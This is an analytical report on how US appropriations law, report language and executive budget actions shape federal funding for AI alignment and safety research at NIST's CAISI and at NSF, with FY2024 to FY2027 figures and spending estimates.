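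The fourth place is the prose of the report, called report language, where most instructions about AI appear. Each chamber's committee writes its own report, and the negotiators of the final bill write a joint explanatory statement. In it, they usually tell agencies to follow both committees' reports wherever the statement does not contradict them. A sentence that only one committee wrote can therefore end up among the final instructions even if no one in the other chamber argued for it.

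Report language is popular partly because it is easy to get. At the House Appropriations Committee's markup on 13 May 2026, Rosa DeLauro proposed that the bill provide at least $30 million for the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials. The committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) records that members rejected this 29 to 25. On the same day they adopted a package of changes to the bill and report by voice vote, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The subcommittee's chair puts such a package together beforehand, and a sentence encouraging AI research is much easier to add to it than a new sum in the bill.

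House rules also make it harder to name CAISI in the spending bill's text, because a member can object on the floor to money for a program that no law authorizes. House leaders usually waive the rule, but a center that exists only by executive decision is more vulnerable to such an objection than one that Congress created. Passing H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law, would remove that problem.

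### What the words require

In the text of a law, "not less than" sets a floor, which means the agency must reserve at least that much for the stated purpose. "Not to exceed" and "up to" set a ceiling but don't require the agency to spend anything. For example, H.R. 8845 lets NIST spend up to $5,000 on official receptions. An official who exceeds a ceiling set in law may violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has provided.

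"Shall" makes an instruction mandatory only in a law. When a bill says that an exact sum "shall be for" a program, lawyers normally read the figure as both a floor and a ceiling. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) says agencies "shall provide access to all necessary data" for certain audits, but because it is a committee report, that sentence by itself creates no legal duty.

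In report language, "directs" means that the committee expects the agency to act and will ask about it later, while "encourages" means that the committee would like the agency to act but leaves it room to decline. The Senate's FY2027 statement for a different spending bill, the one covering the Treasury, uses both. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), the committee directed the Treasury to brief lawmakers within 180 days on the danger of AI models exploiting unknown software flaws at banks. It encouraged the General Services Administration to give a briefing on cloud security, also within 180 days.

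A committee can also direct an agency to do something without providing money for it. The House's FY2027 report directs the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, to support a new national center for AI and digital evidence, with no additional money. The institute's entire budget under the House bill would be $22 million. If the agency takes money for the center from an existing AI program, the instruction could hurt that program.

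### Lincoln v. Vigil

The Supreme Court ruled on the legal force of such instructions in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). In the late 1970s the Indian Health Service began a program in the Southwest that diagnosed and treated Native American children with disabilities. Congress never appropriated money specifically for the program. The Service paid for it from a lump sum for Indian health care and told congressional committees about its work. In 1985 the Service stopped treating children in the region, saying it would use the staff for a nationwide effort. Children who had been eligible for the program sued.

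The Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that when Congress provides a lump sum, the agency decides how to divide it among the purposes the law permits, and courts cannot review that choice. Statements in committee reports about how the agency should spend the money are not legally binding, so Congress must put any restrictions in the statute.

The Court relied partly on a 1975 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, about a fighter plane. Negotiators on a defense spending bill had written in their report that the Navy should adapt whichever new fighter the Air Force selected. The Air Force picked the F-16, but the Navy chose a plane based on the losing design, which became the F/A-18. A company with a stake in the F-16 version protested. GAO found that the Navy had broken no law, because the instruction was in the report and the act itself gave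 only a lump sum.

The same reasoning applies to alignment research. If a joint statement directed NIST to spend $20 million on interpretability and NIST spent nothing, a university that had hoped for a grant would almost certainly lose a lawsuit. It would have a much better argument if the law included the words "not less than $20,000,000 shall be for interpretability research", though a court might still doubt that the university was the right party to bring the case.

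### Why agencies usually comply

The Court also noted that an agency that ignores what Congress expects may face "grave political consequences". The main one is that the agency has to ask the same committees for money the following year, and its officials have to appear at hearings before the members whose instructions they disregarded.

The CJS bill adds some formal rules, the most important of which is section 505, a standing provision on reprogramming, which means using money for something other than the purposes in the bill and its explanatory statement. As the Senate Appropriations Committee described the rule for FY2026, an agency must notify the committee by letter at least 30 days before it moves more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, between programs. It must also give notice before it creates, substantially expands or reorganizes an office.

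Section 505 gives report language some indirect legal force. An agency may depart from the figures in the statement, but the law requires it to tell the committee first. For a $10 million program, the two limits, 5 percent and $500,000, are the same. NIST could therefore move a small sum into or out of CAISI without telling the committee, but a change large enough to close a research team would probably require a letter.

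The committee cannot veto the change, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overrule the executive branch only by passing a law. Agencies have usually waited for the committee's answer anyway, because they want its goodwill.

Another provision requires each agency to submit a spending plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law. The plan shows appropriators how the agency has divided its lump sums, so they can object before most of the money is spent. The full-year stopgap for FY2025 contained a similar requirement, but the Senate committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF "failed to provide substantive spending plans". In response, its FY2026 bill reduced the three agencies' power to move money between accounts. Of the three, Commerce (through NIST) and NSF matter most for alignment research.

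The penalty was real, but it did not produce the missing plans. The system depends on agency leaders wanting more money and freedom, so it works less well when the administration wants the agency to shrink. For FY2027 the administration requested $729.2 million for NIST's research account, about $115 million less than NIST's own research programs had received the year before. A department proposing such a cut has less reason to worry about annoying appropriators. The White House can also intervene after a bill becomes law. A budget timeline that NIST (2026) presented to its advisory committee includes a stage when the executive branch reviews NIST's spending plan.

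Agencies can be slow to follow instructions in joint statements and committee reports. The FY2026 joint statement, which accompanied the law signed in January 2026, directed the White House science office to repeal a 2022 memo on free public access to federally funded research. The House committee was still waiting in May, so its FY2027 report directs NSF to pause its own access policies until the science office has "had the time" to act, and to send an update within 30 days of the new bill becoming law. I expect a sentence about interpretability would meet similar delays if the administration disliked it, but would work quite well if the agency already wanted to do the research.

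### FY2026, from $1.85 billion to $10 million

Only a small part of the $1.847 billion that Congress provided to NIST in the FY2026 law reaches CAISI. In a statement welcoming the law, ARI correctly described the total as an increase from $1.16 billion, but almost none of the increase went to NIST's own research.

The difference is mostly local projects sponsored by members of Congress. The House calls these community project funding, the Senate calls them congressionally directed spending, and most other people call them earmarks. The following table uses budget figures that NIST (2026) presented in March and updated later in the year. The figure for members' research projects is the research account minus the money for NIST's laboratories.

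| Part of NIST's budget | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's own laboratory programs | $857.2 million | $843.9 million |
| Members' research projects | None | $405.3 million |
| Manufacturing programs | $212.0 million | $212.0 million |
| NIST's own buildings | $87.8 million | $128.0 million |
| Members' construction projects | None | $257.9 million |
| Total | $1,157.0 million | $1,847.1 million |

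NIST's total rose by about $690 million, or 60 percent, but members' projects account for $663 million of that increase. NIST's buildings received $40 million more, while funding for its laboratories, the part of the budget that could pay for AI research, fell by $13 million, or 1.5 percent.

The projects also help explain why the final total was higher than either chamber's original bill, since the final bill probably combined projects from both chambers' lists. The House subcommittee had proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate committee had proposed $1.6 billion, according to Friedman's *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (2025). The American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), leaves projects out of its charts unless otherwise noted, because they badly distort comparisons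 between years.

Some of these projects concern AI. One gives $1,031,000 to a center for artificial intelligence at the University of Maryland, according to *University of Maryland*, an entry in a database kept by CAGW, a group that campaigns against earmarks. Representative Glenn Ivey of Maryland sponsored the project. An alignment laboratory could in principle receive money the same way if its local member of Congress sponsored it. Federal Budget IQ explains that the recipient must be a nonprofit whose work is clearly related to the agency's mission, and that the member must name the recipient publicly.

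A project of this kind has unusually strong legal protection, because the bill adopts the table that lists it and NIST cannot use the money for anything else. Congress can also drop it suddenly, as it did with all such projects in the FY2025 stopgap. A laboratory that hired three researchers on a project grant could have no money for their salaries a year later.

Excluding projects, NIST's research account contained $843.9 million. The joint statement provides "no less than" $55 million of it for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that $55 million for CAISI. The minimum for AI is about 6.5 percent of the account, and the maximum for CAISI is about 1.2 percent.

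The $1.847 billion total is the sum of NIST's accounts and does not reserve money for any program. The appropriation for the research account legally limits how much NIST can spend from it, and NIST must spend the money on its lawful purposes. NIST could legally have spent the laboratory share on other kinds of measurement and none of it on AI.

The $55 million floor is in the joint statement, so NIST could go below it if it notified the appropriators. Agencies usually follow an instruction this clear, especially when they already have an AI program of about that size. But "AI research and measurement" could include a data set for factory robots as well as a test of a model's tendency to deceive its users, so NIST could spend the $55 million as Congress instructed without funding any alignment research.

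The floor also does not show that AI received new money. The laboratories had $13 million less than the year before, so any increase for AI had to come from another field of measurement. But a floor is more valuable in a year like that, because it is an instruction to NIST's managers to find savings elsewhere.

CAISI's $10 million is weaker still, because "up to" permits any amount from zero to $10 million. Commerce could give CAISI $4 million and still comply with the statement, and it might argue that it did not need to notify the committee. Raising CAISI's budget to $15 million would be a clearer departure and would probably require a letter to the committee. The phrase therefore makes it easier to shrink the center than to expand it, which may be the opposite of what many of the center's supporters in Congress intended.

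Summaries often lose these distinctions. ARI's statement on the FY2026 law said that the bill provided "up to" $55 million for AI at NIST, but that amount was a minimum. A letter to House appropriators published by ARI (2026) in April said that $10 million was "allocated" to CAISI, but that amount was a maximum. Both mistakes are easy to make, but they misstate what NIST had to do.

### CAISI's money since FY2024

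The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after it had sent Congress its FY2024 budget request and the committees had drafted their bills, so the institute first appeared in the final agreement, in March 2024. Its funding has been hard to follow since, because requests and committee bills have often given a figure for NIST or for AI at NIST rather than for the institute. The table below shows the closest figure at each stage.

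| Fiscal year | Request | House | Senate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Predates the institute | Predates the institute | Predates the institute | Up to $10 million for the institute |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for AI at NIST, including the institute | Bill did not become law | Bill did not become law | Full-year stopgap; no new sum for the institute |
| 2026 | $325 million less for NIST as a whole | $1.28 billion for NIST as a whole | $1.6 billion for NIST as a whole | Up to $10 million for CAISI |
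| 2027 | $729.2 million for NIST's research account | $725.4 million for NIST's own research; no CAISI sum in the bill's text | $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole | None as of 3 December 2026 |

The center's funding ceiling in FY2026 was the same as its predecessor's two years earlier, although inflation had reduced what the money could buy and AI systems had become far more capable and more expensive to test. The Biden administration's FY2025 request was the only attempt at a large increase, and it failed when Congress passed a full-year stopgap instead.

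The FY2025 stopgap also gave the center little guidance. Because it was not a negotiated bill, it had no joint explanatory statement, so appropriators gave NIST no new figure for AI safety. Commerce then submitted a spending plan that the Senate committee did not consider substantive, which left Congress with little information about how the department meant to divide the account.

The center's spending may differ from the amounts in the table. The House bill sets no expiration date for NIST's research money, so unspent funds can carry over from one year to the next. NIST can also lend staff from its other laboratories to the center, as long as their work fits the account that pays them.

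Even if H.R. 9363 became law and authorized $20 million a year, appropriators could still write "up to $10 million" in the next joint statement. I think changing "up to" to "not less than" would do more for CAISI's stability than raising the ceiling by a few million dollars, because managers cannot safely hire permanent staff with money that may not arrive. Appropriators might also find this change easier to grant, since it would not add to the bill's total.

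### AI in the House and Senate texts for FY2027

In its FY2027 report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the House committee directs NSF to give priority to research that serves national security, and counts efforts to "advance AI and quantum computing" as part of that. It also commends NSF's recent investments in AI and asks for more work on training people to use and build it. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, quotes the report's main passages on AI at NSF.

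The report directs NSF to advance AI but only "encourages" it to support research on the implications of AI for society. The second passage points more toward economics and sociology than alignment. The administration proposed to eliminate the NSF directorate that normally funds those fields, Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences, in FY2027, and the House bill neither accepts nor rejects that proposal.

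An alignment researcher could argue that the stronger sentence covers their work. A military that cannot predict what its AI systems will do has a national security problem, and research that makes those systems more predictable arguably helps to "advance AI". An NSF program officer who already wanted to fund interpretability could cite the passage in support, but another officer could cite it just as easily for a project that makes models faster, which is the more natural reading.

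Neither passage on NSF includes a dollar amount. Both would apply to NSF's research account, which the House wants to cut. The House would provide $6.44 billion for research and STEM education combined, about 21 percent less than the $8.11 billion NSF had for the two in FY2026.

The Senate's FY2027 statement is vaguer in its overview of science funding, where it says only that the money for NSF, NIST and NOAA supports work on AI, quantum science, weather, climate and other "strategic fields". The stated aim is American competitiveness. The Senate Appropriations Committee used a nearly identical sentence in its FY2026 report, so NSF and NIST can learn very little from it about what the committee wants to change.

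The House passages that COSSA quotes and the Senate overview present AI mainly as a field in which the United States must stay ahead. Neither mentions alignment, interpretability or loss of control (people losing the ability to correct or stop an AI system). The White House's AI Action Plan and the amended H.R. 9363 come closer to alignment research because both name interpretability.

On NIST, the House and Senate differ mainly over money. Without members' projects, the House bill's $1 billion research account contains $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration requested. NIST's laboratories would lose $118.5 million, or 14 percent. If the final joint statement repeated the $55 million floor for AI, funding for the laboratories' other work would have to fall by about 15 percent. NIST's managers would then have a strong reason to count as much existing work as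 possible as AI.

The House and Senate totals for NIST can't be compared directly, because the summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans does not specify whether its $1.1 billion includes members' projects. The House total across NIST's three accounts is about $1.3 billion with those projects and $1.03 billion without them. If the Senate figure excludes them, the Senate would give NIST itself more than the House would.

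Whatever the two committees wrote about AI this year has no effect yet. It would guide agencies only if a final bill passed with a joint statement that repeated it or told agencies to follow it. The new Congress can write its own language after 3 January, which will give appropriators another chance to mention interpretability. If Congress instead funds the rest of FY2027 with a stopgap, there may be no new statement. Congress would also have to decide whether NIST's laboratories could use the $405 million that went to members' projects in FY2026.

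## How appropriated money reaches researchers

When the President signs a spending bill, an agency gains permission to commit money, but several officials still have to act before a researcher receives any. The process usually takes about a year for a new program. Each step also gives the executive branch a chance to delay, move or cancel the money, and the Trump administration did all three to research funding in 2025 and 2026.

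### Release of the money

Before an agency can spend an appropriation, OMB must apportion it, as Rock-Torcivia explained in *NIH funding in limbo as OMB misses 30-day deadline* (2026). OMB divides each account into portions, decides when the agency may use them and can attach conditions. It has 30 days to do this after a bill becomes law. Agencies used to receive an automatic portion while they waited, but in 2025 OMB limited it to essential expenses such as salaries, so new grants have to wait until OMB apportions the money.

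NSF received its FY2026 apportionment in the third week of February, about four weeks after the President signed the CJS bill. NIH was still waiting for its apportionment on 5 March, when its 30-day period ended. NASA received its money with limits on ten programs, so OMB can use apportionment to restrict particular programs as well as to delay a whole agency's funding.

The agency also writes its spending plan, which was due on 9 March for the FY2026 CJS bill. If Congress has not specified an amount for alignment research, the agency's managers decide at this stage whether to set one.

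### Budget authority, obligation and outlay

Suppose NSF gives a university $600,000 for three years of interpretability research. The appropriation behind the grant gives NSF budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money. NSF obligates the $600,000 when it makes the award, because the award is a promise to pay. An outlay happens when the Treasury sends cash. Universities normally pay the researcher first and then draw the money from NSF, so the outlays are spread over the three years. Halfway through, NSF might have obligated $600,000 and paid $300,000.

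Budget authority expires if the agency does not obligate it in time. NSF normally has two fiscal years to obligate its research money, so it must obligate its FY2026 funds by 30 September 2027. If NSF ends a grant early, the university keeps the money it has properly spent and loses the rest.

An agency can also obligate a grant in yearly installments. If NSF did so here, the grant would take $200,000 from the first year's budget instead of $600,000, leaving more for other awards. NIH, by contrast, has recently funded more of its grants up front, which is one reason it can spend its whole budget on fewer projects. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that NIH obligated all its money in FY2025 and FY2026 but funded fewer grants each year.

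### Time from law to first salary

NSF's guide for applicants gives typical times for each step after the agency publishes a call for proposals. Researchers get about 90 days to write a proposal, review takes up to six months, and the grants office needs about 30 days to process an award. Together these steps take up to about ten months, not including the time NSF needs to write the call.

The best precedent is NSF's AI safety program. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency posted the call for proposals on 27 February 2023, 60 days after the FY2023 spending bill became law, and the first proposals were due on 26 May. NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, at the end of October, ten months after the bill became law. That is probably close to the fastest possible. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, was a partner in the program, and the staff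 had almost certainly started on the call before the law passed.

The table compares that case with a slower one based on NSF's published times. The slower case also assumes that NSF needs five months to get its money and write the call, and that the professor needs three months to hire someone.

| Step | Fast case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Release of funds, spending plan and call | 2 months | 5 months |
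| Writing proposals | 3 months | 3 months |
| Review and award | 5 months | 7 months |
| Hiring | None, if a student is already in the group | 3 months |
| Total | 10 months | 18 months |

If Congress passed a regular FY2027 bill at the end of March 2027, a new alignment program would pay its first researcher between early 2028 and autumn of that year. The models applicants planned to study might well be out of date by then.

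NSF has some faster options. A program officer can approve an exploratory grant of up to $300,000 without outside reviewers, and can add money to an existing grant. An established program also skips the first row of the table because its call for proposals is already open. This gives advocates another reason to prefer established programs to new ones.

### NSF grants, defense programs and CAISI staff

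At NSF, outside experts rate each proposal, and a program officer uses the ratings to recommend which to fund. This process suits open-ended questions, such as whether researchers can detect that a model is deceiving them by examining its internal workings. Professors choose the problem and publish what they find, and their students become the field's next researchers. But reviewers often prefer proposals that build on established methods, which is a disadvantage in a young field. A typical grant also buys far less computing power than an AI company has.

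DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives much more power to one person, the program manager, who is usually hired for three to five years. The manager proposes a program, sets its technical targets, picks the teams and can drop those that fall behind. This works well when someone can state the goal as a test, such as requiring a defense to stop a given share of attacks on a model. DARPA can also be fast. Its AI Exploration program, started in 2018, aimed to have researchers at work within three months of an announcement, on projects of up to $1 million.

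The weakness of this route is that it depends on the program manager. If nobody at DARPA wants to run an alignment program, researchers have no open competition where they can argue for one. If a manager does start one, a successor may have other interests. The research must also serve a military purpose, and work on basic questions about a model's goals may not produce anything a program manager can measure in eighteen months.

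CAISI can spend its money on its own staff and on contracts. This is the best way to fund work that requires confidential access, such as testing a company's model before release or comparing it with classified information about threats. An employee can start on a new model the day it arrives, while a professor would need a grant and the company's permission. CAISI is poorly suited to long projects that its leaders or the White House might lose interest in, and it trains few students.

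Its biggest problem is hiring. Normal federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and experienced researchers at leading AI companies often earn several times that. Federal ethics rules generally keep employees from working on matters that affect companies whose shares they own, which makes it harder to hire people who have been paid partly in AI company stock. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals.

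Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July 2026 that he wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. A researcher might accept lower pay for two years, particularly for access to unreleased models. CAISI can also borrow university staff under a law that lets the government reimburse their employer. Both arrangements are temporary, so CAISI would still need permanent staff to maintain its tests and train newcomers.

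Higher pay would help only if CAISI also had a larger budget. If each employee costs about $300,000 a year with benefits and overhead, the center's $10 million would pay for 33 people if it spent nothing on computing. At twice that cost per person, it would pay for 16.

### Delay and late cancellation

President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated for programs he disliked. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits how a President can withhold funds. A President can defer spending within a fiscal year if he tells Congress, but only for reasons such as an unexpected event or a chance to save money through efficiency, and not because he disagrees with the program.

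An administration can delay money without declaring a deferral. GAO generally accepts delays while an agency is making a real effort to run its program, so an official who wants to stall has an incentive to blame procedure. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) quotes a former official at NIH's genome institute who described an extra layer of review as a "black hole" where approved grants got stuck. NIH ran about 44 days behind its usual pace in FY2025 and 42 days behind through early July 2026.

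In *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025), GAO found that one such delay, the health department's withholding of NIH funds, broke the 1974 act. NIH had terminated more than 1,800 grants between February and June 2025, and for almost six weeks early that year it had stopped publishing notices of the meetings where reviewers assess proposals. GAO's decisions influence Congress, but they do not force an agency to pay.

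The President has to ask Congress for a rescission to cancel money permanently. He can freeze the funds for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request, and must release them if Congress does not pass a rescission bill. In 2025 Congress approved about $9 billion in rescissions this way.

In a pocket rescission, the President asks Congress to cancel funding fewer than 45 days before it expires, and the money lapses even if Congress does nothing. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that this reverses the default, under which the agency spends the money unless Congress votes otherwise. Cato thought the programs canceled in 2026 were wasteful but still objected to the method.

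President Trump used a pocket rescission on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, the Supreme Court let the cancellation stand at an early stage of the case, holding that the plaintiffs probably could not sue, but did not decide whether the tactic was legal. On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump used the tactic again on $810 million of mostly domestic spending. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* concluded four days later that the President could not withhold the money past its expiration date.

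The 2026 cancellation did little direct damage to science. About $567 million was cut from services for refugees and other non-citizens, and tens of millions from research and nonprofit grants on subjects such as climate change and minority groups, according to NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026). None of the programs named in these accounts funds AI research.

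A pocket rescission could still affect alignment research. NSF's money is exposed to one only near the end of its second year, so the White House could try to cancel unspent FY2026 research funds in the late summer of 2027. NIST's research money normally does not expire, which gives CAISI some protection. Republican leaders have so far rejected a proposal to ban rescission requests in the last three months of the fiscal year. A bill from Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, would require OMB to release funds at least 90 days before they expire, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

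In March 2025 the President canceled $234 million for the National Science Foundation's large facilities (Congressional Research Service, *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, 2026). Congress had labeled the money as emergency funding to keep it outside a spending cap, so it became available only if the President agreed that there was an emergency, and he did not. Advocates offered money with that label run the risk that the President will refuse to release it.

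### The 5 percent limits for FY2026

The FY2026 act tightened the rules on reprogramming. According to MeriTalk, agencies may not use it to create or eliminate programs, relocate offices, or cut more than 5 percent of a program's staff or funding without congressional approval. They also may not use "general savings", including those from staff reductions, to change programs that Congress has approved. Rosa DeLauro said that these and other provisions would restrain the White House through "legally binding spending requirements".

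The appropriations committees normally get notice of a change but cannot legally veto it, so the limit is weaker than the word "approval" suggests. The rule also applies to programs rather than to individual grants, so an agency can terminate a grant without coming near the threshold. If a $20 million alignment program had 30 equal grants, canceling one would cut its funding by 3.3 percent.

Congress set a second 5 percent limit for NSF, saying that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its FY2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that all six traditional research directorates had fallen below it. Together they lost $860 million, or 16 percent, although Congress had kept the overall research account at the same level. The newer technology directorate grew by 46 percent to $901 million. Its gain accounts for about a third of what the others lost, and most of the rest went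 to cross-agency activities, administrative support and polar programs.

The National Science Foundation's computing directorate ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and is the most likely source of an alignment grant. The limit was probably in the explanatory statement, so it is probably not legally binding.

### The $1.4 billion NSF did not award

By mid-September of FY2026, NSF had awarded 6,200 grants, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, 2026). Its obligations were $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion. Quinn's figures came from Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks federal research grants.

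After the fiscal year ended, the New York Times reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026). Two sources told the newspaper that the administration wanted the money for other priorities, including AI and quantum computing. An NSF spokesman confirmed that the agency had moved funds to its own priorities, which he said fit the administration's broader plans.

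At the July hearing, Zoe Lofgren had asked Kratsios about reports that nearly $1 billion of NSF's money was going to a $1.5 billion project backed by his office, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. He said that he did not know the details and that the White House does not choose which proposals NSF funds. In October, Lofgren wrote to NSF asking whether it would spend the money and whether the White House had given it instructions. She said NSF staff had earlier blamed the delay on the late spending bill, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*.

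The late bill explains only part of the delay. NSF had its apportionment by late February, and the administration's interest in another use for the money better explains why awards were still so low in September. If NSF moved $1.4 billion among its programs, the reprogramming rule should have required it to tell the appropriators first. If it only held the money back, the rule may not apply, and the question is whether the delay was an illegal deferral. Lofgren should be able to get a clearer answer if she becomes chair of the science committee in January, since House committees can issue subpoenas.

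The reports describe a large project in support of the administration's goals. Nothing in them suggests that it includes alignment, though alignment researchers could in theory benefit from a shift toward AI. Professors cannot apply for money until NSF offers it in a call for proposals.

### Terminated grants

In April 2025 NSF began terminating active grants under a clause in its standard grant conditions, telling universities that the projects no longer fit its priorities. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) names diversity programs, environmental justice and misinformation as examples. NSF did not accuse the researchers of wrongdoing, and it refused to hear appeals on the grounds that there was no alleged fault to dispute.

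NSF's own list of terminated grants had reached 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion by 21 May 2025, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. This amount is separate from the $1.4 billion that NSF withheld in FY2026. Nearly half the grants were for STEM education. NSF had already paid out some of the money, and courts later restored some of the grants. By June 2026, the grants that were still terminated had $762 million unspent, according to Scott's *NSF grant data update* (2026).

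Researchers have had mixed results in court. On 23 June 2025, in *Thakur v. Trump*, a federal judge in California ordered NSF to restore grants to University of California researchers. Two months later the Supreme Court held, in a case about NIH, that challenges to individual grant terminations probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant. Judge Jia Cobb in Washington then declined to block more than $1 billion in NSF cuts. In November The Guardian (2025) reported that NSF had reinstated 420 of nearly 2,000 grants. In March 2026 Cobb let part of the case, which covers about 1,600 terminations, continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026).

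NSF has also started suspending grants, and these suspensions do not appear in public grant records. Ross reported in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (2026) that NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley in April 2026, claiming that the researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received no foreign funding. NSF had terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025, and a court had restored them.

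Some of the terminated grants fall within AI risk mitigation research. They included projects to help people detect AI-generated deepfakes and a study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, according to The Daily Record's *‘I was shocked and saddened’* (2025). Deepfake detection helps prevent misuse of AI, but it also resembles misinformation research, which is probably why those grants were terminated.

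Public accounts of the terminations do not identify any alignment or interpretability grant, or any award from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, though some may have been terminated. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* lists 85 terminations in the computing directorate, worth $44.6 million, out of 1,043 across NSF. That share, about 8 percent, is small for a directorate of its size, so the administration does not seem to have singled out computer science.

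Alignment researchers may be at greater risk of losing federal funding because of where they work. The Berkeley suspensions covered many unrelated subjects, and Berkeley is home to one of the best-known academic alignment groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The federal cuts at Harvard in 2025 threatened a $566,128 NSF grant for applying a type of machine learning to drug research, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025). A program that spread its grants over more universities would lose less in a dispute between the White House and any one of them.

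## What the federal government spends on alignment research

No agency publishes a total for alignment research, and public records are too patchy for anyone to calculate one exactly. The programs with public figures probably spent $2 million to $8 million of federal money on alignment and interpretability in FY2026. Counting the wider category of AI risk mitigation research raises the range to between $18 million and $67 million. Both ranges are incomplete, mainly because they omit individual university grants and most defense work. For comparison, agencies reported about $4.2 billion for AI research of all kinds in FY2025.

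### Why there is no official total

The closest thing to an official count of federal spending on alignment research is the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across agencies. The supplement sorts federal computing research into twelve areas, including AI, and describes six kinds of AI work. One of the six, the security and resilience of AI systems, includes research on "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", but the supplement gives no dollar figure for any of them.

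Even the total for AI depends on what counts as AI research. NITRD, the interagency program behind the figures, separates "core" spending, where AI is the main subject, from "crosscut" spending, where AI is part of research on something else. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported more than half of the crosscut money in FY2025, much of it for managing large medical data sets. When both categories are counted, NIH is the largest federal funder of AI research, ahead of NSF.

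A single project can also combine safety and capability aims. The Defense Department is paying $7.5 million over five years for a project called SOLIR, which combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. According to *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026), the researchers want AI systems that are more reliable, efficient and transparent. Reliability and transparency reduce risk, while efficiency makes a system more capable, and nobody divides the budget between the two aims.

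Multiyear awards also make it hard to say how much was spent in a given year. In 2024 NSF announced $9 million for an interpretability project at Northeastern University. HigherGov, a database of government awards, shows that NSF obligated $1.6 million at first and a total of $6.2 million by October 2025. The FY2024 figure would be the full $9 million if counted by announcement but much less if counted by obligation, and Northeastern's own spending follows a third schedule.

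The government's totals leave out classified programs, as Federal Budget IQ notes. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, is on NSTC's list of participants but has no row in its spending tables. The National Security Agency is also listed, but NSTC does not name it among the offices that make up the Defense Department's figure.

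A recent change in vocabulary will make this spending even harder to count. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official communications. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA rushed to comply. CAISI has also been renamed, although the bills in Congress were written for it under its old name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* refers throughout to "SI systems". Anyone who searches for grants by keyword will now need both sets of terms.

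### A counting rule

The narrow measure counts programs whose stated purpose is alignment or interpretability. The wide measure counts all AI risk mitigation research, including those programs. Neither counts research that uses AI for some other good purpose, such as the work of an NSF-funded institute that develops AI agents for cybersecurity. That work may prevent a great deal of harm, but it aims to protect computer networks rather than make AI systems safer.

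Both measures cover FY2026, the last complete fiscal year. They count only federal money, so they exclude a charity's contribution to a government program. They spread a multiyear award evenly over its length. When a program's purpose is broader than the measure, the low end of the range excludes the program and the high end counts all of it. This makes the high end too high for the programs it covers, which offsets some of the spending the count misses.

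### NSF's two programs

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which began in 2023, was the first large federal grant program devoted to AI safety. It funded basic research on designing safe and resilient machine learning systems, including autonomous and generative ones. Because that purpose is wider than alignment, the program counts fully toward the wide measure but only toward the high end of the narrow one.

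NSF advertised $20 million for the program over two rounds. Cooper (2024) counts 11 projects in the first $10.9 million NSF announced, an average of just under $1 million each. Part of the money was private. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. NSF also names Good Ventures as a partner, but that foundation funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, so it should not be counted as a second contributor.

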